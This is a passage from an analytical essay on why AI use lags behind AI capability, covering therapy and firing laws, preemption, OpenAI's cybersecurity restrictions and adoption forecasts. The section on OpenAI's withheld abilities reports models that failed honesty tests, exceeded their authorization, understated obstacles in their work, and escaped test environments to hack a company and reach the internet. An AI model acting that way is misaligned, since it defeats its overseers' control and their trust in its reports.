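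Lawful professional use of AI and actual use can therefore change independently. Massenkoff and McCrory count only work-related use of Claude, so a private conversation about panic attacks should add nothing to the observed exposure of counsellors. If millions of people had such conversations while therapists obeyed the law, AI would often be doing something like therapy, but the red area in the March chart would hardly show it.

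Supporters of the bans point to what chatbots have said to people in distress. In one test that Popular Science described, researchers told a therapy chatbot that they had lost their job and asked about tall bridges in New York. The chatbot named one instead of recognising a possible suicide risk. Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association said in *AI therapy chatbots draw new oversight as suicides raise alarm* that such cases called for at least some guardrails. The National Association of Social Workers pushed for the Illinois act after hearing from people who had believed their AI therapist was human.

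On the other hand, many people can't get an appointment with a therapist, and a chatbot costs little and is always available. A ban on therapy products may leave them with general chatbots that nobody designed or tested for therapy. The Illinois act probably does more to stop companies from passing software off as a therapist than to stop people from getting bad advice.

A legislature that wants to change actual use has to regulate general chatbots as well. New York did this for minors in a law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026. From January 2027, companion chatbots may not claim to be human, encourage self-harm or urge secrecy when they talk with anyone under 18 or anyone whose age the company hasn't confirmed. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $25,000. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum warned in the Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe'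 Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026) that several of the prohibited categories were vague, which could make it hard to tell ordinary conversation from a violation.

### Firing decisions in California

On the day he vetoed the therapy bill, Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act". From 1 July 2027, employers in California may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone, according to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a person corroborate the result from the underlying data or from other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. The employer may not use the result if that person can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The worker must also receive written notice that the employer relied primarily on the system and that a person checked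 its output, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

The act restricts something employers already do. According to ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'*, the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who sponsored the act, said workplace monitoring software had led employers to fire people by mistake. Newsom also signed a law that bars lawyers from handing core work entirely to AI.

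Such a rule need not take much time to follow. Suppose a warehouse's software recommends firing 40 people a year for missed shifts. A manager might need three hours to investigate each case from scratch, but only half an hour to check the software's records and talk to the worker's supervisor. The manager would then spend 20 hours a year on these cases instead of 120, so the firm would keep most of the time saving and the task would easily pass the test of halving the time. But the task would probably count at only half weight in observed exposure, because a person has to take part.

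The protection depends on how carefully the person checks. The act doesn't define "primarily relies", so an employer might skip the corroboration by arguing that the software's score was only one of several factors. A manager who approves all 40 recommendations in an afternoon would add little delay but catch few mistakes.

Newsom had vetoed a broader version in October 2025. That bill would also have covered hiring, promotions and most other employment decisions, protected independent contractors, and required notice before an employer used a system. In his veto message, he complained that it required notification for "even the most innocuous tools" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). A version without those parts became law a year later. Opposition from employers and governors can make new limits much narrower without stopping them.

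### Postponements, sandboxes and federal override

The European Union has postponed the duties its AI Act imposes on "high-risk" systems, which include software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. These duties, such as documentation, risk management and human oversight, were due to start in August 2026. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 moved them to December 2027, and moved the duties for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028, as National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment doesn't permit any high-risk use that was illegal before, because the postponed duties had not yet applied. It also added a ban on AI-generated intimate imagery from December 2026.

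Sandboxes can allow uses of AI that the law would otherwise block, as Utah's prescription pilots did. Texas's general AI law, in force since January 2026, created a sandbox in which companies can test AI for up to 36 months without some of the licences they would normally need. The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would let companies apply for two-year waivers from federal rules. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first. The White House also asked Congress for AI sandboxes in March 2026 (Reyner, 2026, *White House Pushes Congress to Override State AI Laws*).

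The White House has put more effort into overriding state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules. In December President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal regulation can displace laws such as Colorado's AI Act. Neither the order nor the statement is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes. But Colorado had already replaced its act in May with a weaker one based on notices, before any court ruled on lawsuits against the original.

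Under the White House framework of March 2026, states should not unduly burden the use of AI for an activity "that would be lawful if performed without AI" (quoted in Los Angeles Times, *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*, 2026). Such a rule would probably leave much of the Illinois act in place, because a person without a licence may not practise therapy either. It might end the act's ban on software that detects emotions, since therapists detect emotions themselves. California's firing rule would also be open to challenge, because an employer may generally fire someone without asking a second person to corroborate the decision.

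The leading bill in Congress doesn't go nearly that far. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would stop states from adding duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but would keep state rules for those who deploy or use AI. A longer draft released in June made a similar division, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Even if the bill passed, Illinois could still restrict therapists' use of AI and California could still require a person in firing decisions.

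The bill is also changing in the states' favour. On 19 November its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will control them from January, which makes a sweeping override of state laws less likely.

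Matt Schruers, who heads a trade group for technology companies, argues that inconsistent rules are especially costly for small firms and may lead some to withdraw services from a state. His group estimates that an override would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue as AI spreads faster. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate therefore largely assumes that state laws are an important reason AI use is low, which an opponent would dispute.

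*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, defended state laws as experiments from which Congress could learn. For example, Nevada forbids therapy chatbots that Utah allows, so researchers could compare what happens to patients in each state, though the use of general chatbots would blur the difference.

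States enacted 131 AI laws in 2025, by the trade group's count, but that count is a poor measure of how much use the laws prevent. Many AI laws deal with matters such as disclosure, and the strictest limits on use apply to narrow tasks, such as providing therapy and firing employees. Therapists are a small part of the workforce, and most managers spend little of their time firing people. So far, the new laws can explain only a small part of the national gap between what AI could do and what people use it for.

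### Abilities that OpenAI withholds

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it blocked the version on general sale from doing the more advanced cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI feared that attackers would use the model for them, and planned to give vetted specialists less restricted access through its Daybreak programme, the Bulgarian newspaper Standart reported. The block could keep a security analyst from using the model for work it was able to do, even if the analyst's employer wanted to use it and the law might have allowed it.

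Massenkoff and McCrory don't list this barrier. It counts as organisational, since neither the law nor a lack of ability causes it, but customers can't remove it by reorganising work or buying better software. More capable models may even bring tighter limits, because the skill that helps owners find flaws to repair also helps attackers find them.

OpenAI has since widened access for some users and narrowed it for others. In early November it offered GPT-6 Cyber to a limited number of customers, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland among those with access to its cyber models. OpenAI decides who may use these abilities, much as a medical licensing board decides who may practise, but without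 the public rules or appeals that usually come with a licence.

On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public with stricter default limits than before. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted these limits hinder some legitimate research. Although the new model was more capable than GPT-6 Astra, it was less useful for cybersecurity tasks that OpenAI permits.

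PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* treated the same release as a loosening of restrictions, because abilities comparable to those of the vetted model had gone on open sale two weeks later. That overlooks the fact that a model may refuse to do some of what it can do when an ordinary customer asks. The warning is still partly justified, since early tests found GPT-6.2 less resistant than GPT-6 Astra to attempts to get around its rules, and OpenAI had to adjust the model's refusals.

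OpenAI had a different reason for cancelling the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company's concern about whether the model stayed "within scope and authorization" and how it described its own work to users. These are model limitations, because a firm can't safely delegate work to a system that exceeds its instructions and misreports the result. Customers had to wait about seven weeks after the cancellation for GPT-6.2. The problem remained in that model, which more often failed to mention obstacles it had met in its work.

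OpenAI also paused some of its own training, first for two weeks in the summer, after models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In September a model in training got onto the internet again, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and using them internally. It resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported that OpenAI now trains these models without internet access and will do so until it considers its safeguards adequate.

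A pause in training delays better systems, which gives use a little time to catch up with what AI can do. When OpenAI instead finishes a model and then blocks some of its abilities, AI can already do more, but the block keeps people from using those abilities.

### Needless delay or protection

Some security researchers object that OpenAI's limits put defenders at a disadvantage. They told TechCrunch, whose report The Vanguard USA summarised, that attackers can avoid such limits by removing the safeguards from open-weight models, which anyone can download. A hospital's security team, for example, might have to wait for approval that a criminal wouldn't need.

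The argument for restricting access first is that it gives defenders time. OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to look for flaws in widely used software and reported what it found, including 948 potential flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, so that maintainers could fix them. Once a flaw is fixed, nobody can exploit it on a computer with the updated software. OpenAI has a commercial interest in presenting its models as powerful and itself as careful, but the repairs are a concrete benefit.

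Both arguments depend on how far open-weight models trail the restricted ones. If they trail by a year, defenders can fix a great deal before attackers have comparable tools, but if they trail by only a few weeks, the limits mostly burden people who follow the rules. OpenAI could therefore make wider access depend on independent tests of what freely available models can do and how well its own safeguards hold. The results might justify lifting a limit in one area while keeping it in another.

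Therapy laws lack a comparable way to find out when a limit is no longer needed. The Illinois act has no expiry date and no exception for supervised trials of AI that talks to clients. Its supporters can reasonably say that companies should show their software is safe before offering it to people who may be suicidal. But to show this, a company would have to run its trial in another state or first persuade the legislature to change the act.

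## Why removing one barrier may not close the gap

The table compares six fields where a barrier fell or rose. The last column is a judgement, because several barriers usually operate at once and nobody has tested them separately.

| Field | What changed | What use did next | What mainly limits use now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription renewals in Utah | The state waived its licensing law, with conditions | A service opened, but doctors still approved every renewal in October 2026 | Legal: the conditions of the waiver |
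| AI eye screening | The FDA allowed diagnosis without a specialist in 2018 | It reached 0.09% of patients with diabetes in 2021–2023 | Organisational: cost for small clinics, links to cameras and records |
| Driverless taxis | States gave permission from 2017, and the cars became good enough later | Almost nothing for years, then more than 500,000 paid rides a week | The supply of cars and passengers, and the law in New York |
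| Customer service | Models improved, and no licence was ever necessary | Firms automated simple requests and left complicated ones to people | Model limitations |
| Software development | Models improved | AI came to write most code at some firms, while releases rose by 30% | Organisational: reviewing code and deciding what to build |
| Advanced cybersecurity tasks | OpenAI blocked them for most customers | Only vetted customers could use the abilities in full | The developer's own block |

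A single barrier can stop a use of AI, so a use can spread only once every barrier is low. This is why OpenAI's block worked at once, while permission in Texas had little visible effect for years. In eye screening and software, a different kind of barrier limited use after the first one fell. Utah replaced a strict legal constraint with a milder one.

Taxis and coding are the main exceptions. Once Waymo had both permission and a capable system, its weekly rides grew fiftyfold in about three years. Software companies keen to use AI went from writing little of their code with it to writing most of it that way within about a year. Unlike eye-screening clinics, these companies each controlled nearly everything the change required.

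Customer service is a different kind of exception, because the barrier that has shrunk is still the most important one, and firms can easily misjudge how much it has shrunk. In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia tried to cut 45 call-centre jobs, saying that a voice bot had reduced the number of calls, Switzer reported. The bank reversed the decision the following month and admitted that it still needed the roles.

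### The arithmetic of a slow step

When AI speeds up part of a job, the benefit depends heavily on the part that stays slow. Computer scientists call the calculation Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used the idea in 1967 to argue that adding processors to a computer brings limited gains. If AI makes a share *f* of working time *s* times as fast, then

*overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)*

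Suppose AI lets a programmer do 94% of a 40-hour week's work ten times as fast. Those 37.6 hours shrink to less than four, and the other 2.4 hours don't change. The week's work now takes about 6.2 hours, so the programmer is 6.5 times as fast. The tasks that AI doesn't speed up used to take 6% of the time and now take 39%.

| Share of time sped up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
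| 33% | 1.20 | 1.42 | 1.49 |
| 94% | 1.9 | 6.5 | 16.7 |

The two shares are the figures for use and feasibility in computing occupations from Anthropic's March paper. They only stand in for shares of working time, since neither is strictly one. If people used Claude purely as an assistant, the 33% would correspond to 66% of their time, and a tenfold speed-up of that work would make them 2.5 times as fast overall.

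In the first row, even a model that did its tasks instantly would save little more time than one that did them ten times as fast. Using AI for more of the week's work would save much more. But the theoretical ratings count a task as feasible if AI could at least halve the time it takes, so AI could be used for every feasible computing task and still make programmers only 1.9 times as fast.

In many occupations, AI probably affects a small share of the working week. *What Work is AI Actually Doing?* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Rana, 2025) found that 5% of tasks accounted for 59% of four million conversations with Claude.

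The formula leaves out the work that AI creates. If the programmer spent four hours a week checking the AI's output, the 6.2 hours would become 10.2 and the speed-up would fall from 6.5 to 3.9. The formula also treats the amount of work as fixed. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who reported that about 27% of the work they did with Claude would otherwise not have happened. Such work may be valuable, but it saves no time on the old tasks. A company, unlike one person working alone, can also put more people on the slow step.

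People can still use AI on the fast steps when another step is slow, but the firm gains less from this and has less reason to pay for AI or reorganise work around it.

### Jobs whose tasks depend on one another

Amdahl's law counts only time. The economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb (2025) consider quality as well in *O-Ring Automation*. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In their model, the qualities of a job's tasks multiply:

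*output = quality of task 1 × quality of task 2 × ... × quality of task n*

One badly done task can spoil the rest. A lawyer who researches a case perfectly but misses the filing deadline has achieved nothing for the client. Workers have a fixed amount of time, and they do a task better if they spend longer on it. When a machine takes over one task, they can use the freed time to do the others better.

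Suppose a consultant spends half her week writing reports and half advising clients. She does both at 60% of the best possible quality, so her output, the product of the two, is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If she could spend the whole week advising, she would do it at 80%. An AI that writes reports at 50% is worse at this than she is, but using it would raise output to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. A firm that compared the AI with her on report writing alone would have rejected it.

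If the AI later writes reports at 90%, output rises to 0.72. The same improvement in her advice now adds 50% more to output than it did when she wrote the reports herself. Partial automation can therefore make the remaining human work more valuable and raise wages. Whether this consultant earns more also depends on how many other people can give the same advice.

In the model, automation can rise suddenly when tasks depend strongly on one another and each is expensive to automate. For example, a firm with output worth $100,000 a year might consider two AI tools that would each make a different task 50% better. One tool would raise output to $150,000, and both would raise it to $225,000. If each tool cost $63,000 a year, the firm would lose $13,000 by buying one and $1,000 by buying both, so it should buy neither. If the price fell slightly, to $62,000, buying one would still lose money but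 buying both would earn the firm an extra $1,000, so it would go from automating neither task to automating both.

The economy as a whole could still change gradually, because firms would reach this point at different times. Change would also be gradual in jobs where each task is useful on its own. For example, a bookkeeper's correct invoices are useful even if the reminder letters are clumsy, so a firm can automate one task at a time and benefit from each.

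In Anthropic's March paper, Massenkoff and McCrory cite Gans and Goldfarb for the possibility that AI affects employment in a job only once it has entered all of the job's tasks to some degree, but they average over tasks for simplicity. If Gans and Goldfarb's model is right, two occupations with the same average coverage could be at very different stages. One might have a single task still done entirely by people, which would prevent any effect on employment, while the other has a little AI in every task.

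### Tasks that cost too much to automate

A firm may also leave a feasible task to people because automating it would cost more than it saved. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Maja Svanberg and colleagues (2024) estimated how often this is true of visual tasks, such as inspecting products. They asked people who knew each task how accurate a system would have to be, estimated the cost of building and running one, and compared that with the wages it would save. The tasks that would have been cheaper to automate accounted for only 23% of the wages that American firms spent on visual tasks.

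In one of their examples, a small bakery has five bakers who earn $48,000 each and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. Automating those checks perfectly would save about $14,000 a year, far less than the cost of a vision system built for the purpose. The same software would save a company with 1,000 bakers about $2.9 million a year, so a task can be worth automating for a chain but not for a small bakery. Small clinics face a similar problem with AI eye exams.

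Some of these costs have since fallen a great deal. Svanberg and colleagues assumed that a firm would have to use its own images to adapt a model to its task. General models that accept photographs can now do some of these tasks from written instructions, which avoids much of the initial expense. The price of using a model about as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, also fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report* (2025). A new estimate would therefore very probably be higher than 23%.

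The price of the model is only part of the cost. The bakery would still need a camera, a link to its ordering system and somebody to act on the warnings. Total spending can also rise as prices fall, because people give the models more to do. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, spending per developer on Claude Code rose twentyfold in nine months.

Cheaper AI also makes new work worth doing. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Found AI Makes Impractical Work Worth Doing* describes analysis, documentation and research that used to cost more than they were worth. When a firm starts doing this work with AI, its recorded use of AI rises, but its staff may still do as much of their old work by hand as before.

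### What 58 firms told Anthropic

In November 2026, Massenkoff and McCrory published *Working with AI*, an Anthropic study of what happens inside firms that adopt AI. They and Nathan Wilmers conducted 66 interviews with leaders, middle managers and front-line staff at 58 American companies, including law firms, hedge funds, dental groups and a trucking company.

The researchers chose firms for variety, not at random, and all of them were Anthropic's customers. TechRadar's *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs toward the tasks* points out that the sample left out firms that had tried Claude and dropped it. The results are therefore weak evidence of how common each experience is, and they probably make adoption look more successful than it is.

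The researchers classified about 300 uses of AI. In 55% of them, firms said they did more or better work, according to the business news site Inc. Russia. Firms had not yet seen a clear benefit in 19%, and the benefit was uncertain in 8%. In roughly one use in nine, firms described a slow step that took away most of the gain. Other steps in the process held back the result in 6% of uses, and checking the output cancelled out the time saved in 5%.

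Interviewees mentioned the amount of output to check as an obstacle 49 times, resistance from staff 43 times, and the need for expert review and testing 42 times. They mentioned sceptical customers 13 times and regulation only four times. Regulation may matter more than that count suggests, because the interviews were mostly about uses that firms had already tried, and a use that the law forbids would rarely come up.

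Many firms picked a process and tried to automate it from the top, but these projects often stalled because they required the knowledge of the experts whose work they were meant to replace. One interviewee compared sharing that knowledge to digging one's own grave, according to Qubit's Hungarian article *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel*. Newer models also made some of the AI software that firms bought outdated within months.

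One company hoped that AI would let it avoid 90% of the hiring it had planned for processing applications. But its staff kept spending more than ten minutes checking some applications that were supposed to take two. At ten minutes each, one person can check six an hour instead of 30, so most of the expected saving disappeared. The staff may have been protecting their jobs, or may have known of mistakes that a two-minute check would miss. At another company, resistance forced managers to withdraw an AI agent that was already in use.

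Buying licences and leaving staff to experiment worked little better. Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds* reports that use remained uneven and mostly limited to single tasks of modest value. Employees may also use the time they save for themselves. Qubit describes a manager who complained that staff spent the ten hours a week AI saved them walking their dogs.

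The firms that reported the most valuable uses of AI had usually changed who did what. They gave one person responsibility for a whole process, or moved people to tasks that models still did badly. Some software developers, for example, began talking to customers and helping to plan products. This fits Gans and Goldfarb's model, in which automation brings gains when workers spend the time it frees on their remaining tasks. But reorganisation may not have caused the gains, because well-run firms may be better at both reorganising and using AI. PYMNTS cites a Deloitte finding that only 34% of enterprises use AI to deeply transform core processes and products.

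Few of the firms had laid people off. Two had dismissed someone after eliminating their role, and five had pushed out employees who refused to use AI. About two-thirds said they were hiring fewer people than they would have without AI, while ten had hired more because of it, mainly to introduce and support it. TechRadar reports that only 11% reduced hiring, possibly because it mistook a share of uses for a share of firms. Other employers have cut jobs more openly. WiseTech Global, an Australian software company, announced in February 2026 that it would cut about 2,000 jobs over two years as part of what it called a "deep AI transformation", according to Switzer.

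Nine of the 58 firms had cut back on contractors, and one financial company had let go of well over 100 abroad. To outsource a task, a firm has to describe it precisely and separate it from the rest of its work. For outsourced tasks, much of the reorganisation that AI requires has therefore already happened, and no employee has to help build their own replacement. The use of AI may catch up with what AI can do soonest in contract work.

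### Whether better agents could remove several barriers at once

A more capable AI agent might remove several of these barriers at once. It could write the missing code to connect programs, check its own output and help managers redesign their processes. The dental practice with an old calendar program would no longer need special software if an agent could operate the program on screen, as a receptionist does. On this view, organisational barriers are really limitations of the models, and they will shrink as quickly as the models improve.

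The interviews provide some support. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that staff without technical training built their own tools with AI. Of about 100 tools the researchers could classify, 80% automated work people had done by hand, such as updating spreadsheets or chasing documents. Many of these employees would previously have had to wait for a developer.

The obstacles that firms name may have changed as well. Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* surveyed more than 500 technical leaders in late 2025. Of these, 46% cited integration with other systems as a challenge, 42% cited data quality and 39% cited managing change. A year later, the interviewees talked most about checking and resistance. One would expect this change if agents had become better at connecting systems. But the two studies used different questions and different groups of people, and technical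 leaders are more aware of technical problems.

AI can take over some of the checking too. In November 2026, Faisal's outlet reported that Anthropic had launched Claude Ship, whose agents review, fix and approve changes to code. How much this helps depends on whether the reviewing agent makes the same mistakes as the agent that wrote the code. Suppose the first agent gets 10% of changes wrong. If the second catches nine in ten of those mistakes, 1% of changes would still be wrong. But if it misses half of them because both agents misunderstood the same rule, 5% would still be wrong.

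In Gans and Goldfarb's model, use could jump if agents do lower several costs at once. The imaginary firm that wouldn't buy either tool at $63,000 bought both at $62,000. An improvement that reached thousands of firms at once could lead many of them to start buying at about the same time. Slow growth in use so far is therefore weak evidence that growth will stay slow.

Of the cases in the table, the argument is strongest for customer service, where the models themselves are the main limit. If a chatbot applied a bank's rules reliably, the bank could give it many more requests without new laws or equipment. For eye screening, an agent could connect the camera to the clinic's records cheaply, even for a small practice, but staff would still have to take the photographs and persuade patients to stay for the exam.

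In software, agents could do more of the reviewing, but someone still has to decide what is worth building. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that human attention has become the bottleneck even there. More capable agents might ask fewer questions, but they might also take on more work that people want to approve themselves.

The argument is weakest where somebody outside the firm has to agree or where the limit is physical. A better driving system would not by itself give Waymo more cars or passengers, or change the law in New York. In Utah, a better system could find missing medical records and agree with doctors more often. That would strengthen the case for ending the doctors' review of each renewal, but the state would still make the decision. Experts who fear for their jobs may even resist a capable system more than a poor one.

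Developers may also have more reason to restrict models as they become more capable, as OpenAI did with cybersecurity. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published legislative proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), they include independent safety tests, with government power to block unsafe models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before developers use a powerful new model to build its successor. Amodei also said Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The agents that are supposed to remove the other barriers could therefore arrive later than the technology alone would allow.

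## How quickly the barriers could fall

Forecasts of how soon AI will take over the work it could do range from months to decades. Some forecasters focus on what the newest models can do, while others focus on how firms organise their work, which changes much more slowly.

### Forecasts of months

In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told the Financial Times that AI would reach human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks. He said most of what lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff do at a computer would be "fully automated by an AI within the next 12 to 18 months", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*. He said the change was already under way.

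The period he named runs from February to August 2027. When the press repeated his forecast in May, a commentator at UTS (2026), an Australian university, pointed out that only 9 to 15 months remained. By early December, only two to eight months remained. For the forecast to come true, most employers of professionals would have to hand most of that work to AI by August, yet McCrory's *Where Is the AI Jobs Apocalypse?* (2026) found that only one in five American companies used AI for anything. The forecast will almost certainly be wrong about how much AI is used. It has a better chance of being right about what AI can do, though the best model still failed nearly half of the simulated bank's requests.

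Microsoft sells Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, and has invested billions in both OpenAI and Anthropic. TechSpot reported that Microsoft expects what Suleyman calls "professional-grade AGI" to win a large share of the business market. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do nearly any mental work a person can.) A forecast that such systems will arrive soon gives customers a reason to buy early.

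Amodei, whose company Anthropic sells Claude, said in 2025 that AI could disrupt half of entry-level white-collar work, as Angelo noted. In a report that year, Anthropic said it expected AI to spread faster than earlier technologies because it runs on computers and networks people already have, anyone who can type or speak can use it without special training, and the models keep improving. The share of American employees who used AI at work had doubled in two years, to 40%. Anthropic also found that use was concentrated in a few regions and a few tasks, which it considered typical of a technology's early years.

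OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines "capability overhang" as the difference between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them at scale. Value is a stricter standard than use. For example, a law firm that drafts every contract with AI and then rewrites each one by hand uses AI a great deal but gets little value from it.

OpenAI's main evidence is that a typical "power user" of ChatGPT uses seven times as much computing power as a typical user, and applies the advanced features to a wider range of tasks. OpenAI concludes that most people could get much more from the systems they already have. Some surely could, but power users may also have jobs that suit AI unusually well, and a nurse or a site manager could not match them just by trying harder. To speed up adoption, OpenAI proposes to publish data on where AI helps, widen access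 through a free version with advertising, and build tools that customers can adapt. OpenAI, which sells computing power, also argues that every person, business and country needs a share of it.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted in February 2026 that adoption had met more resistance than he expected. "Looking at what's possible, it does feel sort of surprisingly slow," he said, according to The Indian Express' *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much*. His remark is more informative than most company forecasts because it doesn't help OpenAI sell its products.

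### Forecasts of decades

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades, even if the models improve quickly. They made this case in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they still expect the effects to be very large.

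One view is that the invention of new methods, the development of products and the adoption of those products each happen at their own speed. A new language model might appear in a few months. A company might then need a year to build it into a reliable program for reviewing contracts, and law firms might need many more years to change how they train junior staff and charge clients. On this view, developing models faster shortens only the first of these delays.

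Narayanan and Kapoor think dangerous uses spread slowly for good reason. AlphaZero, a computer program, could learn chess in hours by playing against itself because a lost game harmed nobody. Driverless cars improved through a similar cycle, in which better software let them drive in harder conditions and collect better data. The process took more than two decades because a company could not responsibly put many more cars on the road until it had learned how the existing ones failed. The delay limits how many people a hidden fault can hurt. Waymo's trouble with construction zones, which came to light after years of testing, supports this argument.

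For less dangerous work, they give other reasons. Much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten, so a system has to learn it separately in each firm, and privacy rules may stop firms from sharing the data. This argument is weaker for programming, where automatic tests give a model quick, harmless feedback.

In September 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* added the slogan "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new ability overnight, but that doesn't show that they use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. In a survey of American doctors, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

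The figure for reasoning models also supports the view that the barriers could fall quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor report that use of these models rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose automatically when to use one, so users did not have to learn anything or change their habits. At least some of what looks like slow human adaptation is therefore poor product design, which a developer can fix with one release.

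### What the slow view now concedes

In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their argument would hold however fast AI methods improved, but they have since qualified this. The guide acknowledges in a footnote that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a conference talk from July, Narayanan said the framework was correct "unless and until" there was some break with the past, such as self-improvement. He still thought no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

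In the talk, Narayanan also split adoption into two stages. In early adoption, individuals learn to use a product, as programmers have with coding agents. In adaptation, whole organisations and industries rearrange themselves around it. He argued that adaptation takes decades and had not really begun even in software. He suggested that it could involve, for example, companies having agents write their programs instead of buying them.

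In November 2026, METR published a study of AI research at Anthropic that bears on this exception. According to *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, the study found that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Critics replied that Anthropic had removed a lot of data from the public version and that its spending on computing had grown even faster than its models' abilities. A doubled rate of improvement is not the kind of break Narayanan described, but it makes such a break harder to dismiss than it was in 2025.

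Critics of the slow view dispute whether past technologies are a good guide. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects the idea that AI is merely a new tool. Supporters of rapid change cited in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) add that capable agents could remove the barriers to their own use. For example, an AI agent might at least draft a plan for redesigning a factory around itself, which an electric motor could not do.

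If each advance in AI has to wait until people have widely deployed the previous one, the speed of progress depends on how long each round of deployment takes. *Lab vs. Life* discusses the possibility that a system with superhuman programming skills would have general abilities that carry over to other work, so it would need less feedback from each new field. Evidence from customer service is not encouraging on this point, since models that were already excellent at programming still misapplied a bank's written rules.

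Narayanan and Kapoor have a stake in the debate too, as they are turning the essay into a book. They decline to say what 2035 or 2045 will look like, which makes their view hard to test. When asked about 2027, they said it would look "pretty much like the world in 2025". That seems about right for most offices, but not for the software companies where AI now writes most of the code.

### Electric motors and the productivity J-curve

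The slow view draws on the economic historian Paul David's study of American factories. Before electricity, a factory had one large steam engine, which drove all the machines through shafts and belts. When electric power became available, owners replaced the engine with an electric motor, left everything else as it was, and gained little. The large gains came when they realised that each machine could have its own power supply and they could arrange the machines in the order of the work. That required new buildings, new training and new ways of managing people. Nearly 40 years passed between Edison's first central power station and a clear rise in productivity.

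Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn measured such delays more systematically in a 2010 study of 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. That average includes many poor countries and measures when use began, not when it became widespread, so it is not a forecast for AI in the United States. More relevantly, countries adopted newer technologies faster than older ones.

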